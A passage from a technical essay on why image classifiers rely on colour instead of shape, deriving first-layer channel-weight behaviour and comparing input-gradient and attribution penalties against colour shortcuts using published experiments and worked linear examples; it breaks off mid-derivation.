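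Language also affects whether a model relies on shape or texture. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2025) gave cue-conflict images to vision-language models, which combine an image network with a language model to answer questions about pictures. These models followed shape more often than their image networks did alone. Rewording the question also shifted the balance, more easily towards texture than further towards shape. The image network must therefore have passed on information about both cues, and part of the preference arose only when the model turned that information into an answer.

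## What a network trained on grey digits does with colour

A network trained only on grey digits has no colour shortcut to learn, but it may still misread the same digits in red or blue. Training on grey digits shapes how the first layer responds to the three colour channels together, but the layer's response to each channel alone still depends partly on its random initial weights.

### Why grey digits leave the channel weights undetermined

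The explanation that follows is original reasoning from the chain rule, not a result quoted from a paper.

The first layer of a convolutional network slides small filters over the image. Each filter has three slices, one per channel, and each slice is a small grid of weights. At position p the filter's response is

z(p) = Σ w(c, q) · x(c, p + q) + b

where the sum runs over the channels c and the positions q within the grid, and b is a constant. Write δ(p) for the derivative of the loss with respect to z(p). The derivative with respect to a single weight is then

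∂L/∂w(c, q) = Σ δ(p) · x(c, p + q)

with the sum running over all positions p in the image. The channel c enters the right-hand side only through the pixel values. In a grey digit these are the same in red, green and blue, so the three derivatives are equal, and each training step adds the same amount to all three slices. The difference between the red and green weights therefore keeps its starting value. The same holds for Adam, a common training method that scales each weight's step by the history of its gradients, because the three histories are identical too. When colour predicts the label, by contrast, that difference is what grows fastest in the first step.

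A filter one pixel wide with red, green and blue slices of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8 responds with 3.0 to full grey ink, 1.2 to red ink, 1.0 to green and 0.8 to blue. Only the response to grey affects the training loss. Slices of 2.8, 1.5 and −1.3 also add up to 3.0 and would fit the grey digits equally well, but their response to blue ink is −1.3. Most networks set negative responses to zero after the first layer, so this filter would output zero for a blue digit.

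One can split each slice into a shared part and a leftover, w(c) = s/3 + d(c), where s is the sum of the slices and the three leftovers add up to zero. For full ink with colour vector a, the response is

ā · s + Σ a(c) · d(c)

where ā is the mean of the three colour values. For red ink in the first example this gives 1.0 + 0.2. The first term is the trained response, reduced to a third because two channels are dark. The second comes from the random start. A change of colour can do harm through either term, and a penalty that equalises the channels removes only the second.

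Weight decay drives the differences between slices towards zero. At each step it multiplies every weight, and therefore every difference, by (1 − ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. Training on the loss restores the sum of the slices but not the differences.

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) provides a partial check, although its purpose was to test whether a language model can tell from a network's weights what the network does. Some of its networks learned KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, from grey images copied into three channels. PyTorch draws the starting weights of a 3×3 filter with three channels between −1/√27 and 1/√27, so any two weights start at most 0.385 apart. After the networks had trained to about 98% accuracy, the largest gaps between channels were 0.367 and 0.345, still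 below that limit. However, each network has several hundred such gaps, so the largest would be fairly close to the limit by chance alone. Comparing every gap before and after training would be a stricter test.

A face recognition study shows the effect of weight decay. In *What's color got to do with it?*, Bhatta, Mery and colleagues (2023) trained networks on grey versions of 3.9 million face photographs, again with three equal channels. They used a learning rate of 0.1, a weight decay of 0.0005 and a momentum of 0.9. Momentum of 0.9 makes each step's effect about ten times as large in the long run, so any difference between the channels' first-layer weights halves roughly every 1,400 steps at the initial learning rate. Training lasted twenty passes through the photographs, long enough for many halvings, and the first-layer weights did end up equal across the three channels.

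A network whose first-layer filters weight red, green and blue equally converts a colour photograph to grey by averaging the channels. A face photograph loses little brightness this way because it has light in all three channels. On test sets made up mostly of colour photographs, the deepest grey-trained network, with 101 layers, was as accurate as one trained in colour, but an 18-layer network lost accuracy when trained in grey. Bhatta and colleagues suggest that shallow networks depend more on simple colour features. If so, the grey-trained 18-layer network did worse because it lacked useful colour information, not because unfamiliar colours disrupted it.

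### Digits in colours absent from training

Training on grey digits shapes all three colour slices of the first-layer weights, whereas training on green digits shapes only the green slice. In images of green digits, the red and blue values are zero at every pixel, so the derivatives for the red and blue slices are zero too. Those slices keep their random starting values, apart from any weight decay, while training still shapes all the later layers.

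Elavarthi, Lee and Ralescu (2023), in *On the Ability of CNNs to Extract Color-Invariant Intensity-Based Features*, tested this situation with three versions of MNIST:

- **Green only:** the ink is in the green channel of every image.
- **One random channel:** each image is entirely red, green or blue, chosen at random.
- **Three bands:** the top, middle and bottom thirds of each image have different colours, in random order.

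Each inked pixel has the same intensity in all three versions, whichever channel holds it, and colour is unrelated to the label. Elavarthi and colleagues trained three copies of one convolutional network, with identical starting weights, on the three versions for 50 passes each. They repeated the experiment with FashionMNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothing and shoes.

| Training images | Test: green only | Test: one random channel | Test: three bands |
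|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, green only | 99% | 40% | 21% |
| Digits, one random channel | 98% | 99% | 97% |
| Digits, three bands | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Clothing, green only | 91% | 49% | 25% |
| Clothing, one random channel | 91% | 90% | 85% |
| Clothing, three bands | 91% | 90% | 91% |

Green digits make up a third of the test set in the first row and contribute about 33 points of the 40% accuracy. The other 7 points come from red and blue digits, so the network classified only about one in ten of those correctly, no better than guessing. The derivation predicts low accuracy on these digits, but not necessarily this low, since random filters can still pass on some information about shape. On clothing, the same arithmetic gives about 28% for red and blue images, so some shape information did get through, possibly because whole silhouettes survive random filtering better than thin strokes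 do.

Training on one random channel per image almost removed the problem, because red digits train the red slices of the filters and blue digits train the blue ones. The slices may still differ, since one filter could detect an edge in red while another detects it in green. A digit coloured in three bands would then produce a combination of responses that never occurred in training. Elavarthi and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the drop from 99% to 97%, and the drop on clothing was larger.

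None of the three training sets is grey, since even the three-band images have ink in only one channel at any pixel. The experiment therefore supports the claim about channels that carry no ink in training, but it does not test how badly a network trained on grey digits would do on coloured ones.

The choice of architecture made only a modest difference. Elavarthi and colleagues trained three standard networks, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet-50, on green digits, and they scored between 39% and 49% on digits in one random channel. Replacing batch normalisation with layer normalisation in the original network helped more, raising its accuracy from 40% to 56% on that test set and from 21% to 47% on the three-band digits. Both methods rescale the responses inside the network. At test time, batch normalisation uses averages stored during training, whereas layer normalisation computes them from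 the current image, so it can restore responses that are unusually weak or strong overall. Layer normalisation can't correct a random filter's pattern of responses, which may be why accuracy stayed far below 99%.

The green-trained network was also confident when it was wrong. Its wrong answers on the three-band digits had an average predicted probability of 92% to 95%, depending on the digit. Discarding low-confidence answers would therefore have removed few of the errors.

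Elavarthi and colleagues propose adding a grey copy of the image as a fourth channel and zeroing the three colour channels in a random share of training steps, so that the later layers sometimes have to work from the grey copy. They report higher accuracy on all the test sets, without giving figures. But when all the training digits are green, the red and blue slices still receive no gradient, so their random responses return whenever a red or blue digit appears with its colour channels switched on.

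### Coloured backgrounds

Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, trained on the original grey digits but coloured the background instead of the ink. The recolouring rule, given in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020), replaces every pixel value of 12 or less, on a scale from 0 to 255, with the matching value of a random background colour and leaves the digit white.

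An ordinary classifier and one that Robey had trained to withstand small worst-case changes to the pixels both fell below 70% accuracy on the recoloured digits. Accuracy on the coloured backgrounds dropped as training continued, and Robey concludes that the classifiers overfitted to the background colour.

The first-layer derivation makes this more specific. Ignoring the faint edges of the strokes, a white digit on a background of colour b has the pixel values

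x(c, p) = b(c) + (1 − b(c)) · m(p)

A white digit on a background of colour b is the sum of a uniform sheet of colour b and a digit in the complementary colour. On a yellow background, which is full red and green with no blue, the white digit stands out only in the blue channel. A filter with red, green and blue slices of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8 therefore responds to the digit's shape with 0.8, compared with 3.0 on a black background, and the yellow adds a constant 2.2.

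Differences between the channels can't explain the whole drop in accuracy. A light grey background keeps the three channels equal but makes a white digit hard to see, and any bright background adds a constant that was absent in training. Robey's test mixes these effects with those of the channel differences. Grey backgrounds of varying brightness would separate them, because the leftover parts of the slices cancel when the channels are equal.

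Training with varied backgrounds raised accuracy on the recoloured digits above 99%. Robey got similar accuracy by sampling the backgrounds at random and by picking the most difficult of several samples. Even a small network, with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, could learn the task once its training images included the colours.

### Photographs in grey and with swapped channels

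The channels of a photograph are similar but not identical. *A Johnson–Lindenstrauss Framework for Randomly Initialized CNNs* (2021) treats each channel as one long list of pixel values. Over 10,000 ImageNet images, it reports an average angle of about 12.5° between two channels and a difference in length of about 9%. With these figures, the squared size of the difference between two channels is a little over 1% of the squared size of their sum. Photographs therefore do train the differences between slices, but the signal is weak unless colour helps predict the label.

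Colour often helps classify flowers, since those of one species tend to look alike. Tests that recolour photographs therefore mix errors caused by learned reliance on colour with errors caused by weights that the training images hardly constrained.

*Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) reported that converting a set of ImageNet photographs to grey raised the error of a network called VGG-M from 27.5% to 51.1%. In *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020) trained networks on photographs in their original colours and tested them on the originals, on grey versions, and on versions with swapped channels. The swap put the green values into the red channel, the blue into the green and the red into the blue, which keeps every edge and texture but turns a red strawberry blue.

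The table gives Singh and colleagues' results for an 18-layer network. The first three columns of figures are for training from scratch. For the last three, they started with a network already trained on ImageNet, trained it further with random colour changes and channel swaps, and finished training on the original colours only.

| Dataset | Original | Grey | Swapped | Original, after swap training | Grey, after swap training | Swapped, after swap training |
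|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 59.1% | 29.9% | 22.9% | 60.2% | 37.8% | 45.8% |
| STL-10 (ten object classes) | 70.3% | 64.1% | 52.5% | 87.2% | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 61.4% | 12.4% | 6.0% | 71.5% | 45.4% | 69.9% |
| Oxford Flowers | 92.0% | 16.9% | 9.7% | 97.2% | 85.4% | 96.2% |
| Oxford Pets | 68.6% | 47.8% | 31.8% | 87.2% | 77.7% | 85.8% |

On every dataset, networks trained from scratch did best on images in their original colours, worse in grey and worst with swapped colours, as one would expect if they had learned to associate colours with classes. In grey, accuracy fell by only about 6 points on STL-10 but by 75 on the flowers. Singh and colleagues found similar patterns with three other architectures, including one that processes only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, and conclude that the dataset matters more than the architecture.

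After swap training, the network classified flowers in swapped colours almost as well as in the original ones. Some of the improvement came from ImageNet training, which alone had already raised accuracy on swapped flowers to 56.3%. Accuracy on grey flowers was still about 12 points lower. Swapping changes the colours of a red petal and a green leaf but preserves the contrast between them, whereas converting to grey can give both the same brightness. A network can therefore learn to tolerate unfamiliar colours and still need colour to distinguish parts of a picture.

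De and Pedersen removed colour information from about 49,000 ImageNet photographs in *Impact of Colour on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021). Turning the photographs grey by removing their saturation lowered a ResNet's accuracy from 78.3% to 67.4%. Setting two of the three colour channels to zero lowered it further, to 43.3% when only red remained, 44.4% for green and 18.6% for blue. This also makes the images much darker, so the comparison with grey images overstates the effect of colour itself.

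Networks often misclassified the blue images as underwater classes such as jellyfish, or as night scenes. When De and Pedersen shifted all hues towards red, the networks tended to predict classes such as pomegranate and red wine. Weights left at their random starting values would be unlikely to produce mistakes that match the colour, so these networks had learned what blue and red usually mean in photographs.

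Newer networks lost less accuracy even then. AlexNet, from 2012, fell from 56.7% to 32.6% on grey images and 0.9% on blue ones. The largest EfficientNet, which was also trained on unlabelled photographs, fell from 86.8% to 80.9% on grey images and 63.2% on blue ones. Two years later, *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) compared 88 pretrained networks on colour, grey and low-contrast grey photographs. Accuracy changed very little for 76 of them. The other 12, including AlexNet and several other small or older designs, scored below 50% on the low-contrast images and were excluded, which makes the overall result look somewhat better than it was. The large drops from 2017 to 2021 are therefore a poor guide to how later networks handle grey photographs.

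### Offsets between channels caused by the lens

A network may find a cue in the difference between two channels even when they have the same mean and almost the same content. Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, found such a cue while training a network without human labels. They cut two neighbouring patches out of a photograph, and the network had to predict in which of eight directions the second lay from the first. They hoped this would require it to recognise objects and their parts.

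A camera lens bends light of different wavelengths by different amounts, a flaw known as chromatic aberration. In some cameras this shrinks one colour channel, usually green, slightly towards the centre of the image, which leaves thin green and magenta fringes along edges. The direction and width of the fringes depend on where they are in the frame. A network that detects them can therefore locate each patch in the frame and work out the answer without recognising anything, which is easier.

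To confirm this, Doersch and colleagues trained a network to predict the absolute position of a patch. On the tenth of images where it did best, its average error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. Removing most of the green–magenta difference raised the error on the best tenth to 0.321. Both of the network's errors are lower than they would be across all images, and content such as sky near the top of a picture can also help predict position, but the increase shows that the colour fringes had helped.

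Channel statistics would not reveal this cue, because it lies in the spatial offset between channels. The first-layer derivation still explains how a network can learn it. When the three channels are equal, a filter's three slices, one for each channel, receive equal gradients. Shifting the green channel slightly makes these gradients differ near edges, and if the shift predicts the answer, the differences add up over many images.

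Doersch and colleagues tried two remedies. The first subtracts from every pixel its component along the direction (−1, 2, −1), which runs from magenta to green. A greenish pixel of (0.2, 0.8, 0.2) becomes (0.4, 0.4, 0.4), while differences between red and blue remain. The second drops two of the three channels from each patch at random and fills them with very faint noise, leaving hardly any offset to measure. Both worked about equally well when the researchers reused the network for object detection, with an average precision of 45.7% for the subtraction and 46.3% for the dropped channels.

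Later work tried to keep more of the colour. *Representation Learning by Learning to Count* (2017) used grey images for 67% of the training and colour images for the rest. This improved the results but did not fully remove the cue, as expected if grey images do not change the channel differences and colour images continue to train them. Training on grey images alone made the network less useful for other tasks. *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) separated each image into a brightness component and two colour components, and blurred only the colour. The blur hides the thin fringes but keeps larger areas of colour, and the brightness component retains the fine detail.

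## How input-gradient penalties work and what each colour version asks for

The remedies of Doersch and colleagues alter the images before they reach the network. An input-gradient penalty leaves the images as they are and changes the training loss instead:

loss = prediction loss + λ · Ω(g)

Here g is the input gradient of an output f of the network, Ω is a formula that turns this list of derivatives into a single number, and λ sets that number's weight in the loss. A suitable Ω gives a network that relies on colour a higher loss than one that relies on shape, even when both classify every training image correctly, while an unsuitable Ω gives it a lower loss.

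### Double backpropagation

The method is older than the colour problem. Drucker and Le Cun (1991), in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, wanted a network whose output changed little when its input changed a little, so they added a term computed from the derivatives to the usual loss. They called this double backpropagation, because each training step sends derivatives backwards through the network twice:

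1. The forward pass takes an image through the network and gives the output and the prediction loss.
2. The first backward pass computes the input gradient. Ordinary training doesn't need this and stops at the weights of the first layer.
3. The program computes Ω from the input gradient and adds λ · Ω to the prediction loss.
4. The second backward pass differentiates the total with respect to the weights. Because Ω depends on the input gradient, this pass also runs back through the calculation in step 2.
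5. The optimiser changes the weights as usual.

The two-pixel formula used earlier to explain input gradients is enough to follow step 4. Write it as f = u·x₁ + v·x₁·x₂, with weights u = 2 and v = 4. For the image (0.5, 0.5) the output is 2, and the input gradient is

(u + v·x₂, v·x₁) = (4, 2)

If Ω is the sum of the squares, it equals 16 + 4 = 20. Its derivative with respect to u is 2 × 4 × 1 = 8, and with respect to v it is 2 × 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 2 × 0.5 = 6. Suppose the learning rate times λ is 0.01 and we ignore the prediction loss for one step. Then u falls to 1.92 and v to 3.94, the gradient shrinks to (3.89, 1.97), and Ω drops to 19.0. The output also drops, from 2 to 1.945. If 2 was the right output, the prediction loss now pushes it back up, and over many steps the network moves towards weights that give the right output with a small Ω.

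Step 4 requires second derivatives, taken once with respect to the inputs and once with respect to the weights. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) found that this slightly more than doubled the training time per batch. They add that some software can't compute second derivatives for every operation. Memory use also grows, because the program has to keep the results of the first backward pass until the second pass has used them. Rieger and colleagues say that even the simplest gradient penalties more than double memory use.

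The method also works for ReLU networks, whose units set negative values to zero and leave positive values unchanged, because the input gradient still depends on the weights. But each unit's slope is either 0 or 1, so training can lower the gradient only by shrinking or rebalancing the weights or by switching units off.

### Which output to differentiate

The choice of f matters most once the network is confident. Suppose there are two classes, and d is the first class's score minus the second's. The network then gives the first class a probability of σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)). The original double backpropagation differentiates the loss itself. For an image of the first class, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to d is −(1 − σ(d)). This is −0.5 at d = 0, where both classes are equally likely, but only −0.0067 at d = 5.

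By the chain rule, every entry of the input gradient contains this factor. A network that is confident and correct therefore has almost no penalty, whichever cue it uses. Doubling all its scores can lower the penalty further. This makes d twice as sensitive to the pixels, but at d = 10 the factor is only 0.000045, so the penalty still falls.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, differentiate the sum of the log-probabilities of all the classes. For two classes, the derivative of this sum with respect to d is −tanh(d/2), or −0.987 at d = 5, so confident predictions still incur the penalty. The weakness is now at d = 0, where the derivative is zero and an undecided network incurs no penalty.

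Ross and Doshi-Velez compared the two choices on a different problem, making networks robust to tiny pixel changes designed to fool them. Differentiating the loss worked slightly better but was sometimes more sensitive to λ, while differentiating the summed log-probabilities sometimes made training unstable. In the colour calculations below, f is the score itself, which avoids both effects.

### Squared gradients and masks

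Ross and colleagues penalise squared gradients at chosen places:

Ω = Σₙ Σᵢ ( A(n, i) · ∂/∂x(n, i) Σₖ log ŷ(n, k) )²

Here n indexes the images, i the input values and k the classes, and ŷ(n, k) is the probability the network gives class k for image n. The mask A(n, i) is 1 where an input value should be irrelevant to the answer and 0 elsewhere. A mask of all ones penalises sensitivity to every input value, as Drucker and Le Cun did, and a mask of all zeros removes the penalty.

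The penalty shrinks the gradients of inputs that should be irrelevant, rather than enlarging the gradients of inputs that should matter, because relevant inputs can properly have small gradients when an image is far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be.

One test used images of 5 by 5 pixels in four colours, with two rules that each separated the classes perfectly. In one class, the four corner pixels all had the same colour, and the three pixels in the middle of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Ordinary networks learned the corner rule every time. When a mask was used to penalise input gradients at the corners, they switched to the top-row rule. This took about 1,000 images with masks, or 5% of the dataset, although 50 were enough when every batch included some.

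Both rules are about colour, but the mask could separate them because they use different pixels. The same is true of Decoy MNIST, in which Ross and colleagues put a small grey square in a corner of each digit image, with a shade that indicated the label. A mask on the square raised test accuracy from 55% to the level of ordinary MNIST.

A digit's own colour is different. Every input value is a(c) · m(p), colour times ink, so one number carries both. For a red 3, one could try the following masks:

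- **The background:** the mask has no effect on how the network responds to red ink.
- **All the inked values:** the mask penalises the use of shape along with the use of colour.
- **The red channel:** the mask covers every value that is not zero, so it hits shape just as hard.
- **The green and blue channels:** the network can still give a high score for "3" to anything with red ink, because that response runs through the red channel alone.
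- **Half of the inked pixels:** the other half still shows the colour perfectly and the shape fairly well.

A mask can only list input values, so it cannot separate colour from shape, which differ in how the network combines those values. Ross and colleagues concede more generally that the mask A is hard to specify when single inputs, such as pixels, mean little on their own.

They also describe building masks without human help, by training a network, masking the input values where its gradients are largest, and training another network with that mask. One round was enough on Decoy MNIST. The method would probably fail on coloured digits, because a colour-dependent network's largest gradients should lie on pixels that usually hold ink. A shape-dependent network needs those pixels too.

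### How large λ should be

Researchers normally choose the penalty strength λ by accuracy on validation data. If those data contain the shortcut, this method favours a network that uses it, as in the experiment of Galstyan and colleagues. Ross and colleagues instead raise λ until the penalty term is about as large as the prediction loss. An error of a factor of ten in λ made little difference to their results, but a far larger λ made the prediction loss negligible, and the network's predictions were then no better than random guesses.

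The construction of two-colour MNIST lets us roughly estimate how strong the penalty must be. On the pooled training data, the best classifier that uses both shape and colour has an average cross-entropy of about 0.35, with natural logarithms, and the best one that uses only shape has about 0.56. A penalty can give the shape classifier the lower total loss only if it adds at least 0.21 more to the loss of the classifier that uses both cues than to that of the shape classifier. A penalty term as large as the prediction loss would be enough, though not by a wide margin, and the network could still rely on colour less strongly instead of ignoring it. On ten-colour MNIST, shape alone can fit the labels, so a much smaller penalty could be enough. However, a stronger penalty helps only if Ω is lower for shape than for colour.

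### Expected gradients

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, replace the gradient in the penalty with attributions. Their loss has the same form, prediction loss plus λ · Ω(φ), where φ is a list of attributions and Ω can be any differentiable function of them. The attributions come from a method that they call expected gradients:

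φᵢ(x) = E[ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ ]

The reference x′ is a random training image, and α is a random number between 0 and 1. The program blends the image with the reference in the proportion α, computes the input gradient of the blend, and multiplies it by the difference between the image and the reference. E is the average over many such draws.

With a fixed reference, this becomes the straight-line average described earlier, usually called integrated gradients. With a black reference, black pixels always get an attribution of zero, even if their blackness matters. Drawing references from the training data avoids this. The attributions then add up to the output for the image minus the average output over the training set.

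Integrated gradients normally takes between 20 and 300 gradient computations per image, too many to repeat at every training step. Erion and colleagues use one random reference from the same batch and one α for each image at each step. They argue that the errors average out over training. To inspect a trained network, they needed 100 to 200 references before the attributions stabilised.

Take f = 2·x₁ + 4·x₁·x₂ and the image (0.5, 0.5) again, and suppose the training set consists of the images (0, 0) and (1, 0). With (0, 0) as the reference, the attributions are 1.5 and 0.5, as before. With (1, 0), the average derivatives along the line are 3 and 3, and the image differs from the reference by −0.5 and 0.5, so the attributions are −1.5 and 1.5. The averages over both references are 0 and 1. They sum to 1, as they should, because the output for the image is 2 and the average output for the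 two references is 1.

The first pixel's value of 0.5 lies halfway between the two references, so the positive and negative differences cancel and its attribution is zero, even though a higher x₁ would raise the output at every point on both lines. Because the attribution depends on the training average, it can mislead a penalty that compares colour channels.

### Comparing channels and following a colour change

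A channel-variance penalty compares the red, green and blue gradients at each pixel. With C channels, and with ḡ(p) as the mean of the gradients g(c, p) at pixel p, one can write it as

Ω = Σₚ (1/C) Σ꜀ (g(c, p) − ḡ(p))²

The penalty is zero when, at every pixel, adding a little red, green or blue changes the output by the same amount. Replacing g with φ gives the same penalty on attributions. Rieger and colleagues tried this second version with expected gradients, on the advice of Erion and colleagues. They describe it in words, as the variance between the attributions of the RGB channels, and the formula is the natural reading of that description.

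A colour-direction penalty measures how the output changes when the whole digit changes colour. Simard, Victorri and colleagues (1991) developed this idea for movements and distortions in *Tangent Prop*. A character stays the same character when it shifts or rotates slightly, so they trained the network to have a chosen derivative with respect to such changes. That derivative is zero for changes that should not affect the output.

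Extending this to colour is simple because the colour vector only multiplies the ink mask. A small step of size ε in the colour direction b changes the image by ε · b(c) · m(p). The derivative of the output along this direction, and the penalty, are

D(b) = Σ꜀ b(c) Σₚ m(p) · g(c, p)

Ω = Σ_b D(b)²

where the last sum runs over the chosen directions. The direction from pure red to pure green is b = (−1, 1, 0). The penalty needs the ink mask, but for a digit of one colour on a black background, the largest of the three channel values at each pixel supplies it up to a constant factor.

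The penalty for unequal gradients across the three channels is stricter than the colour-direction penalty. It imposes two conditions at each of the 784 pixels, or 1,568 per image. The colour-direction penalty imposes one condition per direction, and two directions cover every change that keeps the sum of the three colour values fixed. Equal gradients at every pixel make D(b) zero for these directions, but D(b) can also be zero when the gradients are unequal.

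Rieger and colleagues' own penalty uses contextual decomposition instead of input gradients. It has the form

Ω = Σ_S | β(x, S) − t(S) |

where S is a group of input values, β(x, S) is the contribution that the method assigns to it, and t(S) is the contribution it ought to have. On coloured digits, they choose single pixels as the groups and set t(S) to zero, because one pixel shows a colour but not a shape. The scores come from the forward pass, so no second derivatives are necessary. In a linear classifier without a constant term, the pixel contributions simply add up to the output, and the penalty can't reach zero unless the output does. It is useful only when the network responds to combinations of pixels.

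### A linear example

The following example does not come from a paper. It has two equally common classes and two colour channels, red and green. Digits of class +1 are always pure red, and those of class −1 are always pure green. Every digit has full ink on the same 100 pixels, and each class has 10 more inked pixels of its own. A linear classifier with no constant term must output +5 for class +1 and −5 for class −1.

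The colour solution puts a weight of +0.05 on the red value and −0.05 on the green value of each shared pixel. A red digit scores 100 × 0.05 = 5 and a green one −5. The shape solution puts +0.5 on both channels of the 10 pixels that belong to class +1, and −0.5 on both channels of the 10 that belong to class −1. This gives the same outputs on the training images, since 10 × 0.5 = 5. If the colours are swapped, only the shape solution still classifies every digit correctly, and the colour solution misclassifies them all.

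| Penalty | Colour solution | Shape solution | Lower for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient, all inputs | 0.5 | 10 | colour |
| Variance of gradients across channels | 0.25 | 0 | shape |
| Variance of attributions, black baseline | 0.0625 | 0.625 | colour |
| Variance of attributions, training average as baseline | 0 | 0.3125 | colour |
| Squared colour-direction derivative | 100 | 0 | shape |

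**Squared gradient.** In a linear classifier the input gradient is the list of weights, so this penalty is ordinary weight decay. The penalty is 0.5 for the colour solution (200 weights, each with a square of 0.0025) and 10 for the shape solution (40 weights, each with a square of 0.25). Colour has the lower penalty because it uses more pixels. For a fixed output, using ten times as many pixels makes each weight a tenth as large, which divides the sum of the squares by ten. Spreading the colour weights over all the inked pixels of each class gives the lowest possible penalty, about 0.45. That classifier also fails when the colours are swapped, giving a green digit of class +1 a score of about −4.5. A higher λ cannot help, since it strengthens the preference for colour until all the outputs shrink towards zero.

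**Variance of gradients.** In the colour solution, the two gradients at each shared pixel are 0.05 and −0.05. Their mean is 0 and their variance is 0.0025, so the penalty over 100 pixels is 0.25. In the shape solution, the two gradients are equal at every pixel, so the penalty is zero. Any linear classifier with zero penalty responds identically to red and green ink, and here it can separate the classes only by the position of the ink.

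**Variance of attributions with a black baseline.** For a red digit, each shared pixel has a red attribution of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 and a green attribution of −0.05 × 0 = 0. Their variance is 0.000625, which totals 0.0625 over 100 pixels. In the shape solution, 10 pixels have attributions of 0.5 and 0, with a variance of 0.0625 per pixel and a total of 0.625. Green digits give the same totals.

The green attribution of a red digit is zero whatever the green weight is, because the digit's green input is zero. The penalty is therefore a quarter of the sum of squared attributions, and it does not measure whether the two weights agree. Like the squared gradient, it favours whichever cue covers more pixels.

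Erion and colleagues had a related scaling problem with a different penalty, which encourages neighbouring pixels to have similar attributions. A network could reduce that penalty by shrinking all its attributions, so they first divided the attributions by their standard deviation. Dividing the channel variance here by the sum of squared attributions gives both solutions a score of exactly 0.25, so the penalty no longer favours colour, but it doesn't favour shape either.

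For a linear classifier, the **variance of attributions with the training average as baseline** is the variance of the exact expected gradients. The average training image has red and green values of 0.5 at the shared pixels, so a red digit is 0.5 above the average in red and 0.5 below it in green. With the colour solution, the attributions are 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 in red and −0.05 × (−0.5) = 0.025 in green. They are equal, so the variance is zero.

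In the shape solution, a pixel that belongs to class +1 has an average of 0.5 in red and 0 in green, and a red digit's attributions there are 0.25 in red and 0 in green. A pixel that belongs to class −1 is blank in this digit, and its attributions are 0 in red and −0.5 × (0 − 0.5) = 0.25 in green. Each of these 20 pixels has a variance of 0.015625 across the two colours, for a total of 0.3125.

This penalty rewards the shortcut. At a shared pixel, the differences from the average have opposite signs in the two channels, so the attributions can be equal only if the weights are opposite, as they are in a colour detector. At the class-specific pixels, the variance is zero only if the weights applied to the training digits' ink are zero.

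The single random reference that Erion and colleagues recommend makes matters worse in this example. Half the time, the reference belongs to the same class as the image, so every difference is zero and so is the penalty. Otherwise, the penalty on the shape solution is 1.25. Its average is therefore 0.625, while the penalty on the colour solution stays at zero. The average for the shape solution is twice the value for exact expected gradients because the penalty squares the attributions, which stops their random errors from averaging out.

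With ten colours the condition is more complicated, because each colour differs from the average in its own way. But a colour is usually above the average in some channels and below it in others, so equal non-zero attributions still need gradients of opposite sign. A network can also satisfy the penalty by having zero gradients everywhere, which means it gives the same answer to every image.

**Colour-direction derivative.** Moving a red digit towards green lowers the red value and raises the green value at every inked pixel. For the colour solution the derivative is 100 × (−0.05 − 0.05) = −10, and its square is 100. For the shape solution it is 10 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. Because the classifier is linear, changing the digit fully from red to green changes the colour solution's output by exactly −10, from 5 to −5.

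This penalty constrains the classifier less, which can matter when a digit has more than one colour. For example, a classifier could add to the shape solution a pattern of +0.05 in red and −0.05 in green on half of the shared pixels, with the signs reversed on the other half. The pattern adds nothing to the score of a digit that is all red or all green, and the colour-direction derivative remains zero. But if a digit of class −1 is red on the first half and green on the second, the pattern adds 5, which cancels the correct score of −5. The variance of gradients is 0.25 for this classifier, so a penalty on that variance would discourage the pattern. The three-band digits of Elavarthi and colleagues are a test of this kind.

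In the example, masking the 100 shared pixels would remove the colour solution without affecting the shape solution. Real digits have no fixed set of pixels that could be masked this way. Even in the example, the mask would not force the weights at the class-specific pixels to be equal in red and green, so a recoloured digit could still score zero.

### Brightness and large changes of colour

Making the red and green gradients equal stops a classifier from using the difference between the two channels, but it can still use their sum. Suppose the green digits in the example were darker, with a value of 0.5 instead of 1, and the classifier had a weight of +0.2 on both channels of every shared pixel and a constant term of −15. A red digit would score 100 × 0.2 × 1 − 15 = 5, and a green one would score 100 × 0.2 × 0.5 − 15 = −5. The variance of the gradients and the derivative along the red-to-green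 direction would both be zero, but the classifier would not use shape. It would separate the digits by brightness, the shortcut that Kehrenberg and colleagues found in digits converted to grey.

Adding brightness as another colour direction would make the penalty favour shape, because the derivative as a red digit gets brighter is 20 for the brightness classifier and 5 for the shape solution. However, the shape solution can't bring this penalty to zero. In a linear classifier without a constant term, making a digit 1% brighter makes the output 1% larger, so the derivative always equals the output, and a strong penalty would shrink both. A network with constant terms, or one that rescales its responses to the current image, can avoid this problem.

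A more general weakness is that a gradient describes only tiny changes to the input. Ross and Doshi-Velez describe their penalty as one on infinitesimal changes, and *Right for Better Reasons* (2021) criticises input gradients for only approximating the decision boundary. Recolouring a digit from red to green is a large change, because it shifts every inked pixel by the full range of two channels.

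A nonlinear classifier shows how badly this can go wrong. Let r be the average of red minus green over the shared pixels of the original example, so that r is 1 for a red digit and −1 for a green one, and let the output be

f = 5 · tanh(5r)

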